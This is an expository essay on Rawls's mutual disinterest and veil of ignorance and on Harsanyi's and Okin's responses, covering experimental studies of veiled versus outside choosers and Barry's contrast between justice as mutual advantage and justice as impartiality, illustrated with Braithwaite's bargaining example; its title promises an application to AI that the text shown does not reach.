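# Self-interest and impartiality in Rawls's original position: Brian Barry's critique and what it means for idealizing human wills for AI

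## What is mutual disinterest, and why did Rawls build it into the original position?

The original position is an imagined situation in which people agree, unanimously and once and for all, on the principles of justice for the society they will live in. The American philosopher John Rawls (1921–2002) built *A Theory of Justice* (1971, revised 1999) around it. The people in it, whom he called the parties, do not know their own wealth, talents, religion or values. They also take no interest in one another's interests, an assumption Rawls called mutual disinterest. The British political philosopher Brian Barry argued from 1973 to 1995 that Rawls's design joins two incompatible ideas of justice.

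Rawls wanted an alternative to utilitarianism, the view that a society is just when its institutions produce the greatest total satisfaction. On that view, large gains for some people can make up for losses to others, even a loss of liberty. He adapted the social contract of Locke, Rousseau and Kant so that the parties choose principles of justice rather than set up a government. These principles apply to what he called the basic structure of society, meaning its constitution, its system of property and its main economic and social institutions. The agreement is hypothetical, so it does not bind anyone as a real promise would. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains that Rawls meant it to show what people's existing convictions about justice commit them to.

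### How the parties choose

Rawls's veil of ignorance is the rule that the parties do not know their own place in society. He illustrated its purpose with a man who knows that he is rich. This man may find it rational to propose that welfare taxes count as unjust, and if he knew that he was poor, he would probably propose the opposite. Behind the veil he does not know whether he is rich or poor, so he cannot tailor his proposal to his own wealth. The parties also do not know their attitude to risk, their generation or their society's level of wealth, but they do know general facts, including economics and the laws of psychology.

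Ordinary bargaining then becomes impossible, because a party who threatened to hold out for better terms would not know which terms were better for him, and a group that conspired against the rest would not know how to favour itself. Since all the parties have the same information and reason in the same way, Rawls could treat what any one of them would choose as what all would agree to.

People who do not know what they value still need a basis for choosing. Rawls's answer was primary goods: rights, liberties, opportunities, income, wealth and the social bases of self-respect. These are useful for almost any plan of life. Some people may turn out not to want a large income, perhaps for religious reasons, but nobody will force them to take it.

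Rawls argued that the parties would settle on two principles. The first gives everyone the same basic liberties, such as the vote, free speech and freedom of conscience, and no economic gain can justify cutting them back. The second allows social and economic inequalities only if the better positions are open to all under fair conditions and the inequalities benefit the least advantaged as much as possible. That last requirement is the difference principle. Rawls's opening argument against utilitarianism is that someone who wants to protect her own prospects has no reason to accept a lasting loss merely because it increases the total benefit. He made this argument conditional on the absence of strong and lasting benevolence, so the parties' choice depends a good deal on the motives he gave them.

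### The circumstances of justice

The parties know one particular fact about their society: the circumstances of justice hold there. Rawls took this idea from David Hume, who had asked when justice would be pointless. In *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume imagined nature supplying everything that anyone could want. Nobody would then mark off property, just as nobody does with air. He next imagined people who cared for every other person exactly as for themselves. They would need no promises or boundary stones, and Hume thought that close families already come near to this. At the other extreme, he described a besieged city dying of hunger, where people take whatever will keep them alive and the rules of property lapse. Human societies normally lie between these cases, where justice is useful.

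Hume's earlier statement is better known. In *Of the origin of justice and property*, part of the *Treatise of Human Nature*, he traced justice to scarcity together with "the selfishness and confin'd generosity of men". He thought philosophers had greatly exaggerated how selfish people are. He wrote that it is rare to meet someone who loves any single person better than himself, but equally rare to meet someone whose kind affections, added together, do not outweigh the selfish ones. Limited generosity matters as much as selfishness in this account because these affections favour family and friends, so two devoted fathers who both need the same field will quarrel much as two misers would.

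Rawls said that his account added nothing essential to Hume's. His objective conditions are that many people share a territory, resources are moderately scarce, and people are similar enough in strength that none can dominate the rest. His subjective conditions are that people have different plans of life, press conflicting claims, and have limited knowledge and judgement. Hume wrote of selfishness, but Rawls shifted the emphasis to conflicts between people's plans, which can arise even when the plans aren't selfish.

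### What mutual disinterest means

Each party seeks the principles that will best advance her own aims. Because she does not know what those aims are, she tries to get the largest share of primary goods. Rawls compared this to a game in which each player tries to score as many points as possible, without caring how the others score or how large the gap is between them. He admitted that the comparison is imperfect, since nobody is trying to win.

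The definition can be made exact with some notation that Rawls did not use. Let *x₁* be one party's share of primary goods and *x₂* another's, and suppose the first party ranks outcomes by *x₁ + b·x₂*. If *b* is positive, she has some affection for the other party. If *b* is negative, she bears him a grudge or wants to come out ahead of him. Mutual disinterest means that *b* is zero, which rules out both affection and hostility.

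Rawls added a special assumption to the usual idea of rationality: that a rational person does not feel envy. Such a person, he stipulated, will not accept a loss just so that others have less, at least while the differences stay within limits and do not rest on injustice. He left envy out at the start because it tends to make everybody worse off. He knew that real people are envious, so later in the argument he asked whether a society run on the chosen principles would keep envy weak.

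Mutual disinterest does not restrict what the parties' aims may be. Rawls observed that every aim is an interest *of* some self, but only some aims are interests *in* oneself. Someone who lives for wealth and prestige is an egoist, while someone who lives for her church or for famine relief is not, yet she too needs money, time and legal protection that other people want for other purposes. Once the veil lifts, the parties may well find that they love others and want to see them succeed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Rawls compared the parties to trustees. A trustee may not sacrifice her beneficiary's interests to please the other trustees, however generous the beneficiary is. The same entry suggests that Rawls dropped the phrase about taking no interest in each other's interests from the revised edition, perhaps to meet the complaint that the parties are selfish. But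 the revised text keeps nearly the same words in §3 and §25, and the definition did not change.

In §25, Rawls listed twelve elements of the initial situation that a theorist could vary, including the parties' motivation. He gave three variants of it: mutual disinterest, which he glossed as "limited altruism"; some degree of social solidarity and good will; and perfect altruism. The first gloss is puzzling, because people who are indifferent to one another do not seem to be altruists of any sort.

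Luc Bovens (1994), in *Rawls on Mutual Disinterest and Hume's Subjective Circumstances of Justice*, found a contradiction in Rawls, who denied that the parties are egoists but also identified their disinterest with the selfishness in Hume's account. Bovens resolved it by distinguishing a rule about the parties' motives from information they have. The rule is that, while choosing, a party takes up only the interests of whichever person she imagines being. The information is that they are choosing for a society of moderately selfish people. He compared the parties to players who fix the rules of a card game before the deal. The players need to know how many packs they will have and how keenly everyone will play, but it doesn't matter whether anyone feels competitive while discussing the rules.

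The distinction is sound, and it lets us read "limited altruism" as a description of the citizens for whom the parties choose. But Bovens leans too heavily on the word "selfish". Rawls needs the parties to know that citizens' claims will conflict, and the claims of two rival religious orders can conflict even if neither order is selfish.

The ambiguity probably arose as Rawls revised his theory. *Justice as Fairness* (Rawls 1958), an article that preceded the book, had no veil of ignorance. It described people already living together under established practices, who are by and large "mutually self-interested" and roughly equal in power. They propose principles for judging complaints, knowing that whatever they accept will bind them later in circumstances that nobody can foresee. In the article, self-interest was the motive of the members of society themselves, though Rawls allowed that the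 self-interested units might be families whose members were devoted to one another. In the book, he gave the motive to the imaginary choosers and called it mutual disinterest.

### Why Rawls did not make the parties kinder

Rawls had several reasons for assuming mutual disinterest, some stronger than others. One was that a theory of justice should assume as little as it can. If the argument began from extensive natural affection, its conclusions would be in doubt wherever people lacked that affection. His clearest example was freedom of conscience, where parties who suppose that their religious aims may be wholly opposed can still agree on equal liberty. A critic might reply that zero is a value of *b* like any other, and that assuming no concern for others is not obviously a weaker assumption than assuming a little. The best answer on Rawls's behalf is that terms people could accept without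 affection should also suit people who have some, while terms that rely on affection may fail among strangers.

Rawls also wanted the parties to reflect the situations in which questions of justice come up, where people have competing interests and feel entitled to press them. He wrote that disputes about justice would not occur in a community of saints devoted to one clearly defined ideal, because everyone would settle every question by looking to the common goal. But he thought conflicts between saints with different ideals were the most tragic.

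A further reason came from Kant. Mutual disinterest leaves people free to adopt whatever final ends they like, subject only to the principles the parties agree on. Had Rawls made the parties altruists, his argument would have supported those principles only for people whose aims were already compatible with altruism. Bovens's reading suggests another reason, concerning people who have learned to put someone else first. Suppose the victim of an injustice has adopted her oppressor's interests as her ends. Parties who took over those ends might see nothing wrong with her position, but parties who attended to her own interests would see the injustice.

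The reason that bears most directly on benevolence is that assuming benevolent parties gives no definite result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks whether the parties should care about one another half as much as they care about themselves, or a fifth as much, and finds no clear answer. Rawls added that benevolence is a second-order desire, because it aims at whatever is already good for other people. Telling a father to love both his children doesn't help him decide which one to educate when he can afford to educate only one. Rawls concluded that benevolence towards many people needs principles of justice to guide it when their claims conflict, which makes it awkward to derive those principles from benevolence. He also made the separate and more contested claim that mutual disinterest, combined with the veil of ignorance, has much the same effect as benevolence.

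A perfect altruist can decide what to favour only if somebody else wants something for himself. When other people have such wants, the altruist favours whatever produces the greatest net balance of satisfaction, which is why Rawls called classical utilitarianism the ethic of perfect altruists. But Rawls pointed out that if everyone votes to do whatever everyone else wants to do, there is nothing to decide.

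A case with two people shows the problem. Let *u₁* and *u₂* measure how far an option satisfies each of them. If each wants only what the other wants, then *u₁ = u₂* and *u₂ = u₁*. Any two equal scores satisfy these equations, whatever the option, so neither person has a basis for ranking the options. Suppose instead that each person has a stake of their own, *x₁* or *x₂*, and gives the other's satisfaction a weight *b* between zero and one. Then *u₁ = x₁ + b·u₂* and *u₂ = x₂ + b·u₁*. These equations have a definite solution, *u₁ = (x₁ + b·x₂)/(1 − b²)*, so the first person can rank the options.

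So the regress is a problem only for people who have no wants of their own, and it is no argument against moderate good will. Rawls seems to have seen this, since he inferred only that the parties must have some separate interests which may conflict, and he granted that complete disinterest might prove an oversimplification. The missing value of *b* is a real difficulty for moderate good will, but a theorist could try several values and see whether the parties' choice of principles changes, which Rawls did not attempt.

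### Whether the theory is egoistic

Rawls denied that principles chosen by people who care nothing for one another must be egoistic. He recalled that Schopenhauer had made a similar complaint against Kant, and replied that the complaint rests on confusing the parties with citizens. The parties are characters in an argument, with motives the theorist gives them, whereas citizens are real people who know their own position and could exploit it. A citizen with an effective sense of justice who declines to do so because the principles forbid it is not acting as an egoist. The parties' motives affect hers only indirectly, through the principles they choose and the character that people develop when they grow up under just institutions.

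The parties cannot adopt egoism as a principle. Rawls required principles to be stated without proper names, which rules out "everyone is to serve my interests" and any special exemption for me. He also required principles to rank conflicting claims. General egoism, which lets everyone do as they please, fails this requirement because it leaves the outcome to force and cunning. It enters the theory only as the disagreement point, the condition the parties are left in if they cannot agree.

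Rawls gave the parties a capacity for a sense of justice, but they don't use it to judge which principles are fair. Its only role is to assure them that everyone will keep the agreement, and they must not promise what they could not bear to carry out.

This answers the charge that Rawls recommended selfishness, but it does not yet explain why a just citizen should care what such people would choose. Rawls answered that the moral content of the original position lies in the conditions placed on the parties, above all the veil, and that she already accepts these conditions or could come to accept them on reflection. He conceded that he could instead have given the parties moral beliefs, for instance that nobody should profit from unmerited advantages. He left such beliefs out chiefly for clarity, so that the parties would face an ordinary problem of prudent choice.

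## Does self-interest behind a veil have the same effect as benevolence?

Rawls argued in §25 that mutual disinterest combined with the veil "achieves much the same purpose as benevolence". He was answering an objection he expected from some readers, that the parties would reach acceptable principles only if they cared about one another. He had in mind the American philosopher Ralph Barton Perry, who held that the right standards are those people would agree on, after reflection, in conditions of impartiality and good will. Behind the veil, a party who might turn out to be a landowner, a farm labourer or a member of an unpopular sect has to ask, for her own sake, how each proposal would treat all of them, so she considers the same people a benevolent person would.

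That much is hard to dispute, but the claim is more ambitious if it also means that the parties would choose the same principles as benevolent people. Rawls seems to have meant this too, since he wrote that his assumptions achieve the effects of other assumptions that look morally more attractive. Whether he was right depends on what benevolence recommends when people's interests conflict, and the best-known answer in his day was the utilitarian one.

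### The sympathetic spectator

In §30 Rawls compared the parties with an impartial sympathetic spectator, a figure he traced to Hume and Adam Smith. He began with a less specific definition, under which a social system is right if an ideally rational and impartial observer who knew all the relevant facts would approve of it. He had no objection to this definition, which leaves open what the observer would approve of. The observer might approve of exactly those societies that satisfy Rawls's two principles.

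Utilitarianism follows once the observer is also perfectly sympathetic. He imagines himself in each person's place and feels a copy of that person's pleasure or pain. The pains cancel some of the pleasures, and he approves in proportion to what remains. He therefore approves most of the society with the largest total satisfaction, however unevenly it is distributed. He needs complete knowledge for this, because a mistake about anyone's life would distort the sum. The parties in the original position reach impartiality with no sympathy and hardly any knowledge about themselves.

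Rawls thought that the spectator goes wrong by merging many people's desires into one system. He quoted a question from the utilitarian J. J. C. Smart. If it is rational for me to suffer at the dentist's to prevent a toothache, why is it not rational to choose a pain like that of the dentist's visit for Jones when nothing else will spare Robinson a pain like the toothache? The obvious reply is that Jones gets nothing in return. Rawls concluded that utilitarianism "mistakes impersonality for impartiality". He preferred to define impartiality from the standpoint of the litigants, who choose the principles that a judge will use to settle their claims.

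### Harsanyi's equal-chance argument

Self-interest can lead to the spectator's conclusion without any sympathy. The economist John Harsanyi argued this in papers of 1953 and 1955, before Rawls published his account of the veil. Harsanyi imagined someone choosing between societies, knowing that she will have an equal chance of occupying each position in the one she picks. Suppose there are *n* people, and let *uᵢ* measure how well off she would be in the place of person *i*. Her expected utility is then *(u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ)/n*, the average. On the standard theory of choice under risk, a rational person maximizes her expected utility, so she picks the society with the highest average utility. Amiel, Cowell and Gaertner (2009) explain in *To be or not to be involved* that Harsanyi's approach allows either such a person or an uninvolved outsider, such as a public official, to make the evaluation.

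Harsanyi's result was awkward for Rawls, and Barry later used it against him. It supports the claim that self-interest behind a veil can have the same effect as benevolence, but only the utilitarian kind of benevolence that Rawls wanted to avoid.

The disagreement is easier to see in an example where three people must live under policy A or policy B. The numbers measure how good each person's life would be.

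| | Policy A: 10, 10, 10 | Policy B: 40, 20, 6 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total (sympathetic spectator) | 30 | 66 | B |
| Average (equal-chance chooser) | 10 | 22 | B |
| Worst position (maximin) | 10 | 6 | A |

The spectator and the equal-chance chooser cannot disagree here, because dividing both totals by three does not change which is larger. Maximin is the rule of picking the option whose worst outcome is best. A party who follows it looks only at the person who would have 6 under policy B and chooses policy A.

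### What the agreement depends on

All three choosers are impartial, so impartiality alone does not settle whether A or B is better. For a self-interested chooser, the answer depends on how she should handle risk. Rawls did not recommend maximin for ordinary decisions. He thought it suited a chooser who has no reliable probabilities, who cares little for gains above the minimum she can guarantee herself, and whose other options have outcomes she could hardly accept. The numbers in the table don't show whether the last two conditions hold. Choosing policy A looks timid if a life at 6 is comfortable, but sensible if a life at 6 means losing one's freedom of worship.

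Rawls denied that the parties could assume equal chances of occupying each social position. They know nothing of history and cannot list the positions they might occupy, so they have no evidence for any set of probabilities. He also rejected the principle of insufficient reason, the rule that we should treat possibilities as equally likely when we have no grounds for favouring one. A defender of Harsanyi can reply that the equal chances express the moral idea that each person counts equally, and were never an estimate of anything. This is a good reply, but it makes equal concern for everyone a premise of the argument before the chooser consults her own interests.

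The parties have another reason for caution, since they must not promise what they could not bear to carry out. A gambler who loses may do whatever he can to recover his losses, but the parties have to accept the result. So a person could rationally take some gambles that he could not honestly agree to. If the person at 6 would find the arrangement unbearable, the parties have a reason to avoid policy B even if they are not unusually timid.

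A person can choose the policy that maximin recommends in a particular case without being infinitely cautious. Critics often say that only an infinitely cautious person would follow maximin, but that is true only of following it in every case. Suppose the numbers in the table are incomes and the chooser's utility from an income of *x* is *−1/x²*. Policy A then gives her −0.0100, while policy B gives an average of about −0.0103, so she narrowly prefers A. Economists would call her fairly risk-averse, but not infinitely so.

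The same calculation shows how the chooser and the spectator could disagree. The chooser's utility function describes how she feels about gambles, while the spectator needs to know how much satisfaction people get from their incomes. Someone might hate gambling with her income even though each extra unit would please her as much as the last. In that case, the self-interested chooser would favour policy A and the sympathetic spectator would favour policy B. Harsanyi's argument that the two agree works only if the utilities that govern choices under risk also measure how well people's lives go.

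The equal-chance chooser and the spectator also disagree when population size varies. Suppose one society has two people at 30 each and another has six people at 12 each. The smaller society has the higher average, but the larger one has the higher total, 72 against 60. The equal-chance chooser prefers the smaller society, as does anyone who follows maximin. The spectator prefers the larger one because it contains more satisfaction for him to share.

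Rawls noticed that the two kinds of utilitarianism rest on opposite motives. In his view, total utility is the ethic of perfect altruists, while average utility is the ethic of a single rational person who does not mind risk. The equal-chance chooser expects to live one life and does not know which. Rawls explained the spectator's reasoning with an image from the American philosopher C. I. Lewis, in which someone is certain to live everybody's life, one after another. That person would live two lives at 30 in the smaller society and six at 12 in the larger.

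The equal-chance chooser's preference also depends on who takes part in the lottery. Harsanyi's chooser is certain to exist. Suppose instead that she is one of six possible people, only two of whom will exist in the smaller society, and that never existing counts as zero. Her expected utility in the smaller society falls to 10, because she has two chances in six of a life at 30. In the larger society it is 12, so she now prefers the larger society, as the spectator does. Rawls includes the choice of parties in his list of ways to vary the initial situation. They could be people living at one time, everyone who ever lives, or everyone who might live, and he chose the first. A theorist who wants self-interest to match benevolence has to decide who the parties are before anyone behind the veil can choose.

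### Benevolence without adding up

Rawls could answer that the spectator is a poor model of benevolence, so a disagreement with the spectator proves little. Rawls tried a different model, taken from Thomas Nagel's *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970). A benevolent person imagines that she is about to split into all the members of society. Each will have a separate life and separate memories, so she does not pool their experiences as the spectator does. She also does not gamble on which member she will be, because she will become all of them. Rawls admitted that it is unclear what she would choose, but he found his two principles a more plausible choice for her than the principle of total utility.

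In the three-person example, she knows that her successors under policy B will have 40, 20 and 6, so fear of a bad draw gives her no reason to prefer policy A. If she does prefer it, she must think that the person at 6 still has a valid complaint despite the other two's gains. That is a judgement about what people owe one another, and Rawls designed the original position so that nobody in it would need to make one.

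Rawls nevertheless held that his two principles should guide benevolence, so making the parties benevolent would have gained nothing. On this view, self-interest behind the veil agrees with benevolence because Rawls used the choice made behind the veil to define what benevolence should aim at. A utilitarian will not accept that definition, and the agreement is not independent evidence for the principles.

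A passage in §29 offers better support. There Rawls supposed that the parties want whichever principles will maximize average utility, and he argued that they might still choose his. If a society publicly adopted the principle of utility, its worst-off members would know that it may lower their prospects further for the sake of other people. They would find it harder to believe in their own worth, and average utility might fall as a result. In this case, people with a broadly benevolent aim choose the same principles as people who are indifferent to one another, although the two groups' aims are independent. The argument's weak point is its psychology, since Rawls relied on general observations about self-respect and offered no evidence of how large the effect would be. Even if he was right about the effect, the two groups would have different reasons for their choice.

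### Okin on empathy

The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin (1946–2004) thought that Rawls had misdescribed his own theory. In *Reason and Feeling in Thinking about Justice* (1989), she argued that the language of rational choice hides how much the original position depends on empathy and concern for others. A person who does not know who she is has to think as each person in turn, rather than as nobody in particular, and this includes people whose lives and values are very different from her own. Okin held that real people can do this only if they have strong empathy and are willing to listen carefully to those who differ from them.

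Harsanyi's chooser needs some form of empathy. To fill in the values of *uᵢ*, she must work out how good it would be to live as a devout believer in a secular society, with the believer's convictions in place of her own. Rawls's parties need less empathy because they compare shares of primary goods, and it takes none to see that 6 is less than 10. But primary goods include the social bases of self-respect, and the parties must also judge which outcomes people could bear. They can draw on general psychological knowledge, but someone who had no idea what humiliation feels like probably could not use it well.

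A confidence trickster may understand his victim's hopes very well without caring about him. The parties have a stake of their own in every position, which is motive enough to consider each one, so Okin's argument does not show that they must be benevolent. Her argument has more force for the readers who carry out the thought experiment. A rich reader knows he is in no danger of waking up poor, so if he still gives the poor person's position its full weight, he cannot be doing so out of fear for himself. Rawls left room for this point when he wrote that how well human beings can take on the parties' role is a separate question, and that they will find it difficult to correct for their own inclinations. But the reader's motive need not be empathy, since a sense of fairness might lead him to reason the same way about people he finds hard to understand.

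### Veiled choosers and outside observers in experiments

Experiments can show whether real people make the same choices when they have a stake but don't know their own position as they do when they judge from outside, and they provide some evidence about why. They can't refute a claim about imaginary people whose motives are stipulated.

Aguiar, Becker and Miller (2010), in *Whose impartiality?*, made this comparison with 192 students at a German university. Each group contained three stakeholders and one outsider. The experimenters arbitrarily gave the stakeholders low, medium and high endowments, totaling 120 units of experimental money. Everyone in the group then proposed how to divide another 180 units among the three stakeholders, and a random draw decided whose proposal took effect. Stakeholders knew the size of the three endowments but not which was theirs. The outsiders received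 a fixed fee of 60 units for deciding. Half of them, called ideal observers, also had a fixed endowment of 40. The other half, called impartial spectators, had a low, medium or high endowment like the stakeholders' and knew which it was. The experimenters thought that sharing a stakeholder's position might arouse the sympathy that Adam Smith described.

Over twelve rounds, 68 per cent of the observers' proposals left the stakeholders exactly equal, compared with 57 per cent of the veiled stakeholders' proposals and 54 per cent of the spectators'. The remaining inequality, measured by the standard deviation of the final amounts, was on average 45 per cent larger in the stakeholders' proposals than in the observers', and 68 per cent larger in the spectators'. So people with a hidden stake were less egalitarian than detached observers, although most proposals in all three roles were equal.

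The design cannot show whether Rawls or Harsanyi was right about the veil. The stakeholders' money always totalled 300 units, so a veiled stakeholder could expect 100 on average under any division. Choosing equality therefore didn't lower their expected payoff, and it was the best choice both for someone following maximin and for someone even slightly averse to risk. The observers were also paid 100 units, exactly what each stakeholder would have under full equality. This may have made an equal split look natural to them and distorted the comparison. In the 2013 published version, Aguiar and colleagues called the observers' proposals "fairer", which is a stronger claim than "more equal" but a reasonable one where the original inequality was arbitrary.

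Stakeholders who said they were more willing to take risks proposed more unequal divisions. Aguiar and colleagues found no significant link among the outsiders, and they thought risk attitudes partly explained why stakeholders chose differently. That is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. In their model of whether people departed from equality, the estimated effect of willingness to take risks was 0.17 for stakeholders, 0.14 for spectators and 0.11 for observers. The estimates for the outsiders are imprecise because only 42 people filled each outside role, compared with 156 who acted as stakeholders (some participants did both). Scores on a separate test of cooperativeness did not predict people's proposals in any role.

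When the spectators departed from equality, they tended to favour stakeholders who held the same position as themselves. A stakeholder with a low endowment received on average about 20 units more from a low-endowed spectator than from an observer. The differences were 18 units for the medium position and 7 for the high one, with weaker statistical support. If sympathy produced this pattern, it was sympathy for people in one's own situation, whereas Okin's chooser has to sympathize with everyone. Better information may help people judge more impartially. Aguiar and colleagues describe experiments by the economist James Konow in which relevant information brought outside judges closer to agreement and brought stakeholders' judgments closer to those of the outside judges. His findings count against Rawls's view that benevolence combined with knowledge is too complicated to yield anything definite.

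Other researchers have found that outsiders can be the less egalitarian group. Amiel, Cowell and Gaertner used a questionnaire to compare Harsanyi's two standpoints, the uninvolved judge and the person with an equal chance of being in each position. They found that responses differed systematically between the two standpoints across cultural backgrounds. According to Aguiar and colleagues' account of that study, respondents who judged from outside were more willing to accept policies that moved income from the poor to the rich.

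Traub, Seidl and colleagues (2005), in *Friedman, Harsanyi, Rawls, Boulding*, found that the direction could change within a single study. Participants judged income distributions both with a personal stake and as umpires. When they did not know the chances of ending up with each income, about half were less averse to inequality as umpires and a quarter were more averse. When they knew the chances, about half were more averse as umpires and a quarter were less averse. This may be because people with a stake become especially cautious when they cannot work out the odds, which would fit Rawls's view that missing probabilities matter. But participants gave little support to leximin, a refinement of maximin that moves on to the next-worst position when the worst positions are tied, and expected utility described their choices well.

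The closest match between the two standpoints comes from an experiment with 336 undergraduates at Brown University. Durante, Putterman and van der Weele (2013), in *Preferences for Redistribution and Perception of Fairness*, used twenty incomes, from 11 cents to 100 dollars, in proportion to the distribution of income in the United States. Participants chose a tax rate between 0 and 100 per cent, and the experimenters divided the proceeds equally. Participants chose first as outsiders whose own pay did not depend on redistribution, and then as people who would receive one of the incomes but did not yet know which. When chance alone would assign the incomes, they set an average tax of 49 per cent as outsiders and about 5 percentage points more behind the veil. The difference is statistically significant, and an insurance motive would explain it.

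In sessions where a higher tax reduced the outsider's own pay, participants gave up an average of $2.25, just over a tenth of what they could expect to earn, to reduce inequality among the others. When participants in some sessions later learned their own rank, those in the top half cut the tax to 21 per cent on average and the rest raised it to 83 per cent. So the same people who had chosen almost like benevolent outsiders behind the veil followed their own interests closely once they knew their rank. Durante and colleagues acknowledge one weakness in the comparison, which is that everyone chose as an outsider first, and some may have kept to a similar tax behind the veil to seem consistent.

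These experiments show what people choose more clearly than why, since a veiled participant may prefer equality because she fears a bad draw or because she cares about the person who gets one. Hannah Hörisch (2008), in *Is the veil of ignorance only a concept about risk?*, designed an experiment to separate the two motives. Her 167 participants at the University of Mannheim divided 12 units between a better and a worse position before learning which they would occupy. Every unit moved to the worse position lost half its value, so full equality meant moving 8 units and leaving 4 in each, which cut a person's average payment from 6 units to 4. Participants faced this gamble with nobody in the other position, and most also faced it with a second person there. Their own risks were identical in both cases, so any change in their choices must reflect the other person's presence.

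The men hardly changed, moving an average of 2.7 units alone and 2.8 when someone else was affected, but the women moved 3.7 and 5.0. Across all participants, the difference between the two versions was significant when Hörisch compared each person's two decisions, but not when she compared the group averages. Only 14 per cent chose full equality with a second person present, which gives little support to maximin. The contrast between men and women comes from 40 women and 91 men who faced both versions, and it may not hold elsewhere. In the published article (Schildberg-Hörisch 2010), she concluded more generally that many people behind the veil want equality for its own sake as well as for insurance.

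If the veil and self-interest had already produced all the effects of benevolence, adding a second person should have made no difference to anyone's choice. But it led many of the women, and about a quarter of the men, to make a more equal choice. Rawls could reply that these participants had a concern for others that his parties lack, so their choices don't show what the parties would do. But he could not then cite egalitarian choices in such experiments as evidence for his principles, unless he could show that insurance alone would have produced them.

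## What separates justice as mutual advantage from justice as impartiality?

Barry sorted theories of justice by motive, roughly by whether people want to protect themselves or care about others. In *Justice as Impartiality* (1995), he asked of any theory what motive people have for behaving justly, what makes a set of rules just, and how the two answers fit together. Cross (2001) explains in *A Theory of Impartial Justice* that Barry treated the third question as a test of consistency, which a theory fails if its motive would not lead people to follow the rules it counts as just.

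In what Barry called justice as mutual advantage, people behave justly because it serves their own aims, whether those are bare survival or a whole way of life. Rules are just if everyone does better under them than with no agreement, and the terms reflect what each person could get without one. Self-interest is supposed to give everyone a reason to follow these rules, since everyone benefits from them.

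Under justice as impartiality, people behave justly because they think that what happens to others matters in itself. Rules are just if they are acceptable from every point of view. Nielsen (1994), in *Justice as a Kind of Impartiality*, quotes Barry's requirement that people reach agreement under conditions that "do not allow for bargaining power to be translated into advantage". Barry described the impartial motive in terms he took from the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon. Someone with this motive has a reason to keep just rules even when they work to her disadvantage.

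Justice as mutual advantage is at least as old as Plato, as Vanderschraaf (2011) notes in *Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable*. In the *Republic*, Plato's brother Glaucon presents the view for Socrates to refute. He says that people would most like to wrong others and get away with it, and most fear being wronged without being able to take revenge, so they compromise on laws against wronging one another. Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that people give up their natural freedom to escape violent death and live in more comfort. Pelligra, in *Brian Barry and justice beyond blackmail*, follows Barry in tracing the view from Glaucon through Hobbes and Hume to twentieth-century game theorists. Nielsen traces justice as impartiality to Kant, who asked people to act on principles they would be willing to enact as law for a community in which each person counts as an end.

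### The trumpeter and the pianist

Barry's *Theories of Justice* (1989) opens with a quarrel between two musicians. The Cambridge philosopher R. B. Braithwaite had invented it for his inaugural lecture, published as *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher* (1955). According to Weale's *Brian Michael Barry* (2010), most people thought the lecture had more to do with game theory than with moral philosophy, and Barry made clear which tradition of thinking about justice it belonged to.

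Luke plays classical piano and Matthew plays jazz trumpet in adjoining flats, where each can hear the other. Each would most like to play while the other is silent. For Luke, the worst outcome is both of them playing at once, while for Matthew it is silence. The table shows how they rate the four kinds of evening, with Luke's number first.

| | Matthew is silent | Matthew plays |
|---|---|---|
| Luke is silent | 1/6, 0 | 1/2, 1 |
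| Luke plays | 1, 2/9 | 0, 1/9 |

These payoffs appear in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021). Braithwaite gave only ratios, which Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa converted into numbers between 0 and 1. The numbers describe preferences between gambles, so Luke's 1/2 means that he is indifferent between listening to the trumpet and tossing a coin to decide whether he plays alone or both men play at once. Each man has his own scale, so the table does not show whether Luke's best evening is as good for him as Matthew's is for Matthew.

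If they fail to agree, both will play every evening. This disagreement point gives Luke 0 and Matthew 1/9. A sensible agreement would have exactly one of them playing each evening. If Luke's share of the evenings is *p*, he averages *1/2 + p/2* and Matthew averages *1 − 7p/9*. Compared with the disagreement point, Luke gains *(1 + p)/2* and Matthew gains *(8 − 7p)/9*.

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed that rational bargainers would choose the agreement that maximizes the product of their gains. He proved that only this rule meets four conditions: it leaves no available gain unclaimed, it treats identically placed bargainers alike, it does not depend on the units used to measure each person's utility, and its result stays the same if unchosen options are removed. Here the product is *(1 + p)(8 − 7p)/18*, which is largest when *p* is 1/14. Out of 43 evenings, Luke would play on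 about 3 and Matthew on about 40.

Braithwaite's own division was 17 evenings for Luke and 26 for Matthew. He built on a method of Raiffa's, which first treats the quarrel as a contest over who comes out further ahead. With these payoffs, each man's best move in that contest is to play, so the bargaining starts from the din of both playing. The two men then cooperate in a way that gives them equal gains, which requires a common unit of utility. According to Suppes's (1958) review of *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher*, Braithwaite supplied one by assuming that each man, while the other keeps to his safest strategy, would benefit equally by switching from his own safest strategy to the one that best limits what the other can get.

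With the payoffs above, this makes a unit on Matthew's scale worth 1.2 units on Luke's. The gains are equal when *(1 + p)/2 = 1.2 × (8 − 7p)/9*, which gives *p* = 17/43. Braithwaite defended his common unit with arguments about the geometry of a parabola, but Suppes doubted that these would persuade two quarrelling musicians.

David Gauthier, the best-known modern defender of justice as mutual advantage, preferred another rule in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). With two bargainers, it gives each the same fraction of the most he could gain. The table compares these rules with one that equalizes gains on the original scales.

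| Rule | Luke's share of evenings | Luke and Matthew, out of 43 |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | 1/14 | 3 and 40 |
| Equal gains, original scales | 7/23 | 13 and 30 |
| Gauthier | 4/11 | 16 and 27 |
| Braithwaite | 17/43 | 17 and 26 |

The first two shares and Braithwaite's total agree with scholarly accounts of the case. For Gauthier's rule, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Game Theory and Ethics* has 4/14 and 7/14, which must be a misprint because the shares do not add up to one.

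Matthew does better than Luke under every rule, partly because he tolerates noise better. He rates both of them playing at once at 1/9 and an evening of listening to the piano at 2/9, so he loses little by rejecting an offer that would have him listening most of the time. Luke rates both playing as his worst outcome. Even an agreement to listen to the trumpet every evening would take him halfway from there to his best result, so he is much more eager to settle. Game theorists say Matthew has a threat advantage because he would be hurt less if the talks failed.

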